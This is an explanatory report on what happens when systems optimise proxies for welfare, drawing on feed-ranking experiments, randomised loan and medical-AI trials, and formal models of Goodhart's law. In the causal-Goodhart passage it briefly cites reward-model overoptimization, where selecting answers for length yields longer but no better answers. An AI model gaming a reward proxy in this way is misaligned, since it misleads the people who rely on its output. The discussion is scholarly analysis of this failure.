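Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers could test different rankings without having to modify a company's own from outside. Northwestern University reports that a team led by William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed them chronologically, and a "diversified extremity" feed reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

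The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party, but they did not like, share or write noticeably different posts. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. A feed ranked by engagement can therefore fill up with posts that a busy minority reacts to and most readers ignore.

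The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. This is direct evidence about what users want, but it is limited because Bluesky's users lean left and the engagement feed was the researchers' imitation of commercial ones. Kellogg Insight says that the diversified feed only reduced the prominence of over-amplified accounts, regardless of content, whereas Northwestern University says that it also made toxic posts less likely to appear. If Northwestern's account is right, some of the reduction in toxicity was built into the design, but the higher enjoyment was not.

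### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

Researchers chose the ranking goal in all the experiments on hostility. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a tool that lets users choose it by setting a weight between −1 and 1 for each of the 19 values that Epstein and colleagues studied. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the tool ranks posts by a weighted sum of these scores, as X does with its predictions. If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3 points. It ranks above a post that scores 1 on caring and 6 on wealth, which gets 1 − 3 = −2. The tool only reorders posts that X has already selected, so X's engagement models still determine which posts are available.

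The researchers tested whether people could recognise the result by showing them two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by value. In the first experiment, the tool used a single value that the participant held strongly, and people identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the second, participants set the weights themselves and were right 73% of the time if they had changed one weight, but only about 62% if they had changed more.

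Among people who could adjust all 19 weights, the new order had a correlation of only 0.06 with X's. The researchers take this as a sign that X's ranking does not reflect the values users want to see, but it shows only that the two orders differ, because shuffling the posts at random would also produce a correlation near zero. The researchers also asked participants which feed matched their chosen values, not which one they would rather read.

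## Trials of whether loans and diagnostic systems help people

Lenders and hospitals also run experiments, but they usually measure whether a system meets its target, such as more loans repaid or more disease found. A few trials have gone further and asked whether the borrower or patient ended up better off. If W₁ is a person's welfare with the loan or test, W₀ is the same person's welfare without it, and s is the score a model gave them, the quantity to estimate is

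$$\tau(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,W_1 - W_0 \mid s\,]$$

Nobody can observe the same person's welfare both with a loan (W₁) and without one (W₀), and approved applicants differ from refused ones in many ways besides the loan. Assigning loans at random makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference in their average later welfare estimates τ, the average effect of a loan.

### Rejected applicants in South Africa

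For *Expanding Credit Access* (2008), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The lender charged 200% a year on four-month loans. A scoring model made a recommendation on each application, and staff made the final decision. From September to November 2004, staff at eight branches set aside 787 applicants whom they would normally have refused but did not consider hopeless. Software picked 325 of them at random and told staff to approve them. Staff had a financial reason to be cautious, and lent to only 53% of those selected. Karlan and Zinman compared all the selected applicants, whether or not they received a loan, with the rest of the 787, so the effects of receiving a loan would have been roughly twice those they measured.

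Interviewers who knew nothing of the experiment surveyed 626 of the households six to twelve months later. Selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. All the applicants had jobs when they applied, so the loans probably helped some people keep their jobs, for instance by paying for transport. Selected applicants' mental health was 0.15 standard deviations worse, mainly because of stress. However, J-PAL, a research centre that promotes such trials, notes that symptoms of depression fell among men. An index of all the outcomes was 0.07 standard deviations higher for selected applicants. Their credit scores were no lower two years later, which makes it less likely that the loans had trapped them in debt.

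The lender was probably right that these applicants were riskier. Of those who got loans, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary new borrowers. But the lender still made about $32 on each of these loans. Refusing such people kept the default rate down but reduced both the lender's profit and the applicants' welfare.

### Phone loans in Nigeria

Phone lenders rely more on models. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, studied a Nigerian lender that scores applicants by how they use their smartphones. First loans averaged about $15, usually for 28 days, at 15% to 22% a month. The trial included 46,937 people who installed the lender's app between August 2019 and February 2020. The lender approved half of them regardless of score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its usual cut-off to the rest.

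The researchers interviewed 1,618 applicants about three months later. For people below the cut-off, automatic approval raised borrowing from the lender by about $30 and well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly through fewer symptoms of depression. It had no clear effect on income, spending or the ability to cope with emergencies. Offering larger first loans did not improve well-being further. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), reaches the same conclusions.

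Here too, lending to avoid default would have conflicted with lending to improve welfare, because the people who gained were those the model would have rejected. In the whole sample, 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. Default did them limited harm because the lender charged no late fee and only refused to lend to them again.

The size of the effect calls for caution, because Björkegren and colleagues cite an average gain in mental health of 0.105 standard deviations from cash transfers, which give people far more money. The interviews covered only 3% of the people in the trial, and everyone interviewed had answered a text message. Slightly fewer people from the automatically approved group took part. If borrowers in trouble ignored the message, those who replied would look happier than the group as a whole. Borrowers also still owed 46% of what they had received, so some had yet to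 feel the cost of repaying.

### Late fees in Malawi

Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, studied Kutchova, a phone loan in Malawi that uses a credit score based on customers' mobile money transactions. They compared customers just above the score's cut-off with those just below it, who should be almost identical apart from their access to loans, rather than assigning loans at random. Access to a loan of about $1.40 raised the share of people satisfied with their finances by 12 percentage points, from 55%. It had no clear effect on debt, savings or a broader index of financial security.

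Borrowers repaid only 38% of loans in full and on time. The fee was 10%, with another 12.5% after 15 days and a further 10% after 30, although the published terms gave the late fee as 2.5%. A loan of 1,000 kwacha therefore brought in the following amounts.

| Borrower repays | Total paid (kwacha) | Lender's gain or loss, before other costs |
|---|---|---|
| On day 14 | 1,100 | +100 |
| On day 16 | 1,225 | +225 |
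| On day 35 | 1,325 | +325 |
| Never | 0 | −1,000 |

A loan counted as a default after 45 days, so a model trained to predict default would score the first three borrowers equally. A model trained to predict profit would score the borrower who pays on day 35 highest. Brailovskaya and colleagues expect scoring to move towards predicting profit. In about a fifth of late repayments, the borrower had the money in their account, and the system collected it within a day of the deadline with the late fee added. A profit target would therefore favour people who make expensive mistakes. In the British loan records, however, predicting profit instead of early default would have helped immigrants whom examiners undervalued. Whether profit is the better target therefore depends on how the lender earns it.

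The researchers ran a randomised trial of a 15-minute automated phone lesson about the loan's costs. People offered the lesson knew more about the terms but borrowed slightly more. Nine months later, the share who had defaulted at least once was 1.6 percentage points higher than the 19.7% in the comparison group. The lesson quoted the official late fee of 2.5% because the researchers did not yet know the real one.

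Borrowers can repay more without being better off. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* describes repayment plans for people with overdue digital loans. The plans led more people to settle their debts but did not improve their welfare beyond restoring their access to credit.

### What the credit studies leave open

Robinson, Park and Blumenstock (2022) reviewed studies of digital credit and found little evidence of consistent benefits to borrowers, but no study had found statistically significant harm. Some borrowers could still be worse off even if the average effect shows no harm. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* says that descriptive studies record growing problems with debt stress, overcharging and predatory debt collection. Such studies cannot establish how borrowers would have fared without the loans.

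The trials also provide little evidence about the applicants lenders most want as borrowers. The South African and Nigerian lenders both gave loans to people they would otherwise have refused, but neither refused people it would otherwise have approved. The studies therefore estimate τ only for people at or below the cut-off. In the invented example at the start, the safest borrowers gained least. To test for that pattern, a lender would have to randomly refuse some of its best applicants. In Nigeria, the benefit seemed larger for people with lower scores, but Björkegren and colleagues treat this result as speculative.

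### Polyps found during colonoscopy

Diagnostic models are usually trained to predict whether an image shows disease, which is a proxy for improving health. Finding disease improves a patient's health only if the disease would have caused harm, treating it early works better than treating it later, and the benefit outweighs the harm from tests and treatment.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, growths that occasionally turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks possible polyps on the live video. Researchers have tested it unusually thoroughly. An American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) panel reviewed 44 randomised trials, according to Patient Care's *AGA Issues Guideline on AI Technology in Colonoscopy* (2025).

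The systems help doctors find more polyps, but Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance* (2025) describes the additional ones as low-risk. In a press release quoted by Patient Care (2025), Shahnaz Sultan, a co-author of the guideline, said the software was detecting "easy-to-detect lesions". Removing a harmless polyp takes time and carries a small risk of bleeding, and a patient with polyps on record may need another examination sooner.

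The trials left the effect on cancer uncertain, so the panel also used a microsimulation, as Sultan (2025) explains in *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*. This kind of model simulates individual patients' lives and totals the outcomes. It can estimate how many cancers a rise in detection would prevent, but the estimate depends on how often the modeller assumes the extra polyps would have become cancerous.

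In March 2025 the AGA panel decided it could not recommend for or against the software. The BMJ's guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, came out soon afterwards. According to The Hospitalist (2025), the BMJ panel recommended against the software, although the two organisations had collaborated on reviewing the evidence. The panels therefore probably disagreed less about the software's performance than about how to weigh an uncertain reduction in cancer against extra procedures. The AGA planned to update its guideline within one to two years, as more evidence on patients' outcomes appeared.

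### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which included 105,934 women, used a measure closer to health. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard. In the other group, commercial software rated the X-rays from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Screening with the software found 29% more cancers without more false alarms and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, as The ASCO Post reports in *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

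The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Many are found because they cause symptoms. Software that only finds more harmless growths would not reduce their number.

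The final results, published in January 2026, show 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). In groups of about 53,000, that is roughly 82 women against 93. AusDoc's headline presents this as a 12% cut, but a difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance. The trial met its aim of showing that the software did not make screening appreciably worse. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21% fewer large tumours. These results are encouraging but are based on even smaller numbers.

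### Overdiagnosis in 1,000 people

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have made the person ill. A pathologist examining the cells will confirm the cancer, so it is not a false alarm, but pathologists' labels do not show which early cancers are harmless.

Suppose ordinary screening of 1,000 people finds 5 cancers, and 2 more cause symptoms within two years. In a similar group, more sensitive software finds 9 cancers, and only 1 more causes symptoms in that time. One of the four extra cancers found would therefore have caused symptoms within two years, while the other three might have done so later or not at all.

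| Screening method, per 1,000 people | Found at screening | Appear within two years | Appear in the following ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive software | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary screening, if the three would have appeared later | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Ordinary screening, if the three were harmless | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

After two years, nobody can tell which of the two lower rows is true. If the three cancers would have appeared later, the software has found them early and the patients may benefit. If they were harmless, three people have had surgery or other treatment they did not need. Waiting ten years would show which is true, provided that nobody screened the ordinary group with the same software in the meantime, since that would add harmless cancers to that group's records too.

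Overdiagnosis also makes a test look more accurate. Researchers often calculate sensitivity as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found}}{\text{cancers found} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

In the example, sensitivity rises from 5/7 (71%) to 9/10 (90%). A harmless cancer counts as a success if screening finds it, but never counts as a miss because it causes no symptoms. If the three extra cancers were harmless, the software found 6 of the 7 harmful ones, or 86%.

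epocrates gives a sensitivity of 73.8% for the comparison group in MASAI. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, this implies that ordinary screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000. Screening with the software found 29% more, or about 6.4. The software group thus had about 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 1.2 per 1,000 include cancers that would have appeared after the two years and cancers that would never have caused illness, and the final results do not include how many there were of each. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* calls the additional cancers "clinically relevant", which doctors can judge only indirectly, from a tumour's size and type.

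If the software mainly finds harmful cancers earlier, the women in its group should have fewer cancers than the others in later screening rounds. The trial has not reported whether the software reduces deaths.

### Google's eye-disease system in Thai clinics

A model can detect disease accurately and still be hard for clinics to use. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, caused by diabetes, that can lead to blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a model for detecting it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were clear enough to grade.

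In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system in eleven Thai clinics. Nurses had previously sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait weeks for an answer. The new system could in principle provide one in minutes, but it rejected poor images, which the clinics often produced. Nurses then had to refer the patient to a specialist, which could mean a long journey.

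Suppose a system is right about 95% of the images it accepts but rejects one image in five. Of 1,000 patients, 760 (76%) get a correct answer that day. Testing only on gradable images leaves out the 200 patients whose images were rejected. Refusing a blurred image is a sensible precaution against missing disease, but an accuracy score does not include the extra time and travel this requires of the patient. Beede and colleagues' study was fieldwork, not a trial, so it cannot show whether the system protected or harmed anyone's sight.

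*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* later tested a deep-learning system at primary care sites in the national programme. Of the patients the system flagged, 79% had the disease, compared with 76% of those flagged by retina specialists. Of the patients it cleared, 95.5% did not have the disease, compared with 92.4% of those cleared by specialists. The system was therefore about as accurate as specialists under working conditions, though large programmes must still take local conditions and workflows into account, according to the paper. The study had no randomised comparison group, and these figures measure diagnostic accuracy, not patients' later eyesight.

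### Why few trials measure welfare

An audit could have established that the South African applicants were riskier than other borrowers, but only lending to some of them could reveal whether the loans helped. Trials like this are rare partly because the outcomes that matter to patients are often uncommon. For a yearly or two-yearly rate that differs between two groups, a common approximation to the number of people needed in each group is

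$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. This gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To detect a rise in cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, a trial needs about 46,000 women per group, slightly fewer than MASAI had. To detect a fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, it needs about 590,000. A trial that is large enough to measure the proxy may therefore be more than ten times too small to measure something closer to health.

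Following patients for longer captures more outcomes, but by then the software may have changed. Sultan described the colonoscopy systems as "version 1.0" and said doctors would need something like version 4.0 before she could recommend it for everyone. Foroutan, Sultan and colleagues also say in *Challenges developing trustworthy living clinical practice* that there are no clear standards for evaluating such tools, even though hospitals have adopted computer-aided polyp detection quickly.

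Digital lenders can assign loans at random fairly easily. The Nigerian lender routinely runs randomised tests in its business, and its software can approve an applicant instantly. Measuring welfare is more expensive, because someone has to find the applicants months later, including those who never got a loan, and persuade them to answer questions. A lender gets repayment data without this work. It may also have little use for welfare data unless helping borrowers raises its profits. In South Africa, managers wanted to know whether stricter lending was costing them money, but a bank holding company took over the lender before it could apply the results.

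## Formal models of optimising a proxy

Trials that measure welfare are rare and expensive, so it would help to know in advance when optimising a proxy is likely to do harm. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have studied this with simplified mathematical models, many of which start from Goodhart's law.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither explains why the measure fails, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms.

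In regressional Goodhart, choosing the cases with the highest proxy values also selects for large errors in their favour. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to the patients with the largest bills. Some of them are very ill, while others had one expensive accident. As a group they are sicker than average, but less sick than their bills suggest.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which its link to the goal was observed. Among people who watch videos for 10 to 40 minutes a day, those who watch longer may well enjoy them more. That pattern may not hold if a feed gets people to watch for six hours a day, because the extra hours may reflect compulsion.

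Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Borrowers who repay on time tend to be financially secure. If a lender starts taking repayments straight from borrowers' accounts on the due date, more borrowers will repay on time, but none will be more secure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from systems that answer questions. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

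Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. The Polish party that published more negative posts after Facebook changed its ranking is an example, if its staff's account is right. The party wanted reach rather than the meaningful conversation Facebook wanted, so it produced what the formula rewarded.

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. They are still worth separating, because only the regressional kind is easy to calculate and correct.

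### Independent, normally distributed errors

Suppose each post in a feed has a proxy score M equal to its true value to the user, G, plus an error E. Both G and E are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. They have the same distribution, so neither is likely to have contributed more than the other to a given total. If the score is p, each therefore contributes p/2 on average:

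$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = p] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,p = \frac{1}{1+1}\,p = \frac{p}{2}$$

The fraction equals the weight that a lender gives to an imprecise credit score. The table shows what happens as the feed becomes more selective.

| Posts shown | Average proxy score | Average value to the user | Correlation of proxy and value among posts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
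| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

Selecting more strictly on the proxy always raises the average value of the selected posts, but only by half as much as it raises their average score. The proxy also becomes less useful for ranking the posts that remain, although its correlation with value falls slowly and never becomes negative.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here the correction halves every score, which leaves the order of the posts unchanged, so the feed would show the same ones. The order can change if some scores are noisier than others. A post that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5. A post that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2.0 and should rank above it.

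In this model, a higher score always means a higher expected value, so the model cannot explain the documented cases in which people ended up worse off. It also does not describe the hospital cost score, whose errors were related to patients' circumstances. That score understated illness more for Black patients, and halving everyone's score would not have changed that.

### Errors with heavy tails

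A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of optimising a proxy depends largely on how heavy the tails are. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

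In an invented example, half of all posts are good, with a value of 10, and half are poor, with a value of 0. The proxy score is a post's value plus an error of at least 1. The error follows a power law, with a probability of 1/x³ of being x or more. The feed shows only posts whose proxy score reaches a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Share of good posts among those shown |
|---|---|
| 1 (every post) | 50% |
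| 11 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 51% |

To reach a score of 20, a good post needs an error of 10, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a poor post needs an error of 20, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000. Among posts that reach 20, good ones therefore outnumber poor ones by eight to one. To reach 1,000, a good post needs an error of 990 and a poor post needs an error of 1,000. These errors are almost equally likely, so a feed of such posts is hardly better than a random one. If the errors were normally distributed, an error of 1,000 would be far rarer than one of 990, and the share of good posts would keep rising with the score.

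The ranking of the posts shown can also be backwards. If posts have value g and the cut-off is m, the average score of those that pass is

$$m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

where β describes how quickly large errors become rare (here it is 4). With a cut-off of 20, the good posts that pass score 25 on average and the poor ones score 30. The poor posts needed a larger error to get in, and large errors from a power law tend to overshoot by more. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates can fall to about −0.5.

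They also estimate how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails and the goal has an upper limit. If the proxy and the goal have an overall correlation of ρ, trouble can start once the selected share falls to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}$$

If a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true objective, the smallest share of candidates that a system can safely choose is nearly half. At a correlation of 0.99 the share is 14%, and safely choosing only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that picks ten posts from thousands is far more selective than that.

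But heavy tails are not always harmful. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, a very high score usually comes from a very high value, and the proxy becomes almost perfect for the highest-scoring items. A few exceptionally good posts could give the goal such a tail.

The worst result arises when the error depends on the goal. If extreme errors are most common among the most harmful options, optimising the proxy can make the expected value of the goal fall without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal. This might happen with quarrels in a feed, if the number of replies overstates a post's value most for the worst posts. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out a version of the theory that does not assume independence.

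El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have been shown. They compared 100,000 algorithms that differed only in how far they adjusted each recommendation after feedback. They chose among them using a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations influenced the user's preferences. Across all the algorithms, this measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the algorithm that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099 points, gave only 986 points of real satisfaction, while another would have given 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it does show that a proxy can correlate strongly with the true goal and still lead optimisation to select an option that serves that goal very badly.

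### A proxy that leaves something out

In the models so far, the proxy measures the goal with some error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that measures some valued things perfectly and omits others. Their model makes the following assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- The attributes compete for a limited resource, such as money or attention.
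- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The proxy counts only some of the attributes and rises with each of them.
- The system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. Otherwise the system could raise the proxy further by shifting some of the resource from an omitted attribute to a counted one.

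In a worked example, a user has 100 minutes for a feed and spends x minutes on posts that start discussions and y on posts that inform. The value of the feed to the user is

$$U = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y = 100$$

The square roots mean that each extra minute of either kind adds less than the one before. The system can measure only x.

| x | y | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
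| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If discussion starts at 20 minutes, optimising x raises U at first. The slope of U is 1/(2√x) − 1/(2√y), which is zero when x and y are equal, so U peaks at 50 minutes each. Beyond that point, each minute moved to discussion lowers U, and the last one adds 0.05 but subtracts 1. A team that tested the change early would see both the proxy and the user's satisfaction rise, and might conclude that raising the proxy raises satisfaction.

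The loss in this example is limited because y cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns unlimited losses. It requires that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction eventually makes the state of the world either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. Mathematicians call this property compactness, and sufficiently strong diminishing returns are one way to get it. Optimising any incomplete proxy will then eventually bring utility down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Savings might be such an attribute, since they can turn into ever larger debts.

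### Which assumptions fail in practice

The model fits social media feeds best, because a user's attention is limited and a post that starts a quarrel takes up space that another post could have had. Even there, the proxy seldom stays the same. Facebook's staff kept revising their ranking formula and eventually stopped counting angry reactions.

The assumption of a binding trade-off fits Netflix's experiment poorly, because viewing rose along with the number of titles that subscribers finished and liked. Netflix was apparently still in the part of the curve where the proxy and the goal rise together, at least for the outcomes it measured.

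The Nigerian phone lender charged no late fees, which limited how much its customers could lose. A lender that can keep adding fees comes closer to meeting the theorem's condition.

The hospital risk score did harm by ranking patients on a biased target, which can happen without any of the dynamics in this model. The model assumes continuing optimisation, but nothing in the selection of patients kept pushing their costs up at the expense of their health.

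### Updating the proxy or limiting the system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the example, y would have to stay at 80 minutes, so discussion could grow only if the user had time to spare.

The other remedy is to update the proxy as conditions change, so that it always counts what people would gain most from. With 80 minutes of discussion and 20 of information, an extra minute of information is worth twice as much as an extra minute of discussion, so the designers should switch the proxy to y, the minutes of information. This works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In theory, combining the two remedies reaches the best possible outcome.

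Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these remedies require designers to know how much each attribute is worth or to hold unmeasured attributes constant, when designers use proxies because they cannot measure everything that matters. He considers a simpler rule of optimising the proxy until things get worse. Designers would then need to know only whether the outcome they care about is improving or declining, but even this can be hard to judge. Harm may be delayed, as when overall activity on Facebook fell two years after the company dropped some quality scores. An apparent decline may also have another cause, as when users said their feeds had got worse during wider criticism of the company.

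The people who update the proxy must also judge the result by the goal. Zuckerberg instead judged a proposed change to Facebook's ranking by the old proxy.

### When a proxy is worse than doing nothing

Neth also criticises the compactness condition. It can hold even when optimising the proxy leaves people better off, because a fairly high minimum for an omitted attribute may limit the damage. It also excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can still do harm in such cases, as in the square-root example.

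He suggests two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one attribute that the proxy omits above its minimum. In that case, fully optimising the proxy cannot produce the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and any feasible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. In that case, optimising the proxy will eventually produce a worse outcome than doing nothing.

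In the example, the best state has 50 minutes of informative posts, so Minimal Balance holds. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting point. A user who starts with 20 minutes of discussion and 80 of information gets 13.4, and no state without informative posts gives more than 10, so optimising the proxy eventually leaves this user 3.4 worse off. Another user, whose feed is poor, starts with only 10 minutes of each kind of post and gets 6.3. Optimising the proxy raises this to 10, which is 3.7 better than before but still 4.1 below the best.

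The distinction affects how to judge a real system. Critics of a feed often compare it with the best feed they can imagine, while its owners compare it with an unranked list, so the two can reach opposite verdicts and both be right. The difference of 4.1 also indicates how much it would be worth spending to measure the real goal instead of the proxy.

Neth argues that harm occurs in the long run but does not say how soon it begins. He also points out that proxies can differ from what people value in ways other than omission. A proxy may give the right things the wrong weights, or count something that people do not value but that is correlated with something they do value. The result about omitted attributes extends to correlated proxies, but the model does not directly cover wrong weights, which are a large part of the dispute over X's ranking.

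### Users with impulsive and reflective preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how much they use it. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps or may have hoped someone would take them away.

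Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which the researchers call moreishness. If it does, the user continues without thinking; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

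A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self wants to leave, but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each costing W. The expected length T and value S of a visit are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

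If S is negative, the reflective self does not open the app. The table gives an invented example with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

In the model, if a platform made its content steadily more moreish, engagement would almost double while the value of a visit fell by 90%, and then the user would suddenly quit. This may explain why some heavy users announce that they are deleting their accounts. The model also suggests that a drop in retention is a late warning sign, since users keep coming back until a visit is worth nothing to them.

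In this example, visits are longest when p is 10/11, where the user looks at 20 items and gains nothing overall. If the platform instead leaves p at 0 and raises q to 0.95, by offering content that holds the user's considered interest for longer, visits also last 20 items but are worth 20 to the user. The two cases cannot be distinguished by measuring visit length.

More engagement is sometimes good for users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement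 and value can rise together, but only up to a point.

The model treats the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants. This is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less obviously so for someone who enjoys an argument and merely feels they shouldn't. The model also assumes that past use does not change future tastes, whereas such changes drive El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation.

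### Learning that does no better than chance

A recommender can also fail because its data leaves out the properties its users care about. *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random* (Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin, 2022) analyses a film recommender that tries different categories, records the user's responses and increasingly recommends the categories that seem to do best. The paper shows that if users choose films by properties missing from the system's data, its recommendations can be no better than random ones, and in extreme cases worse.

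Suppose a viewer likes slow films of any genre, and 30% of the films in every genre are slow. A recommendation system that distinguishes films only by genre can't do better than chance, however long it learns, because every genre will satisfy the viewer 30% of the time. Suppose also that the viewer settles for one of its recommendations every evening, and the system counts any film played as a success. Its recorded success rate is then 100%, and its data show no sign of a problem.

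Zobel and colleagues argue that such gaps are inevitable because a computer works with records of people's actions, not the actions themselves. Developers can repair a gap they know about, but the system may be unable to detect it automatically. The proof shows that complete failure is possible under particular assumptions, not that it is common. The recommenders at Netflix and in Park's news app had evidently learned something, though possibly much less than their users could have told them.

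### Checking the conditions against data

In each of these models, harm follows if certain conditions hold. Checking whether they hold for a particular feed, lender or hospital requires empirical evidence beyond the usual tests of a deployed system's accuracy.

To find out whether errors have heavy tails, a platform would have to check the items with the highest scores, because a random sample contains too few of them. At Facebook, a few posts had scores as high as a billion, which suggests that the scores themselves had a heavy tail. The scores alone can't show whether those posts were extraordinarily valuable or extraordinarily overrated, but asking users about them could.

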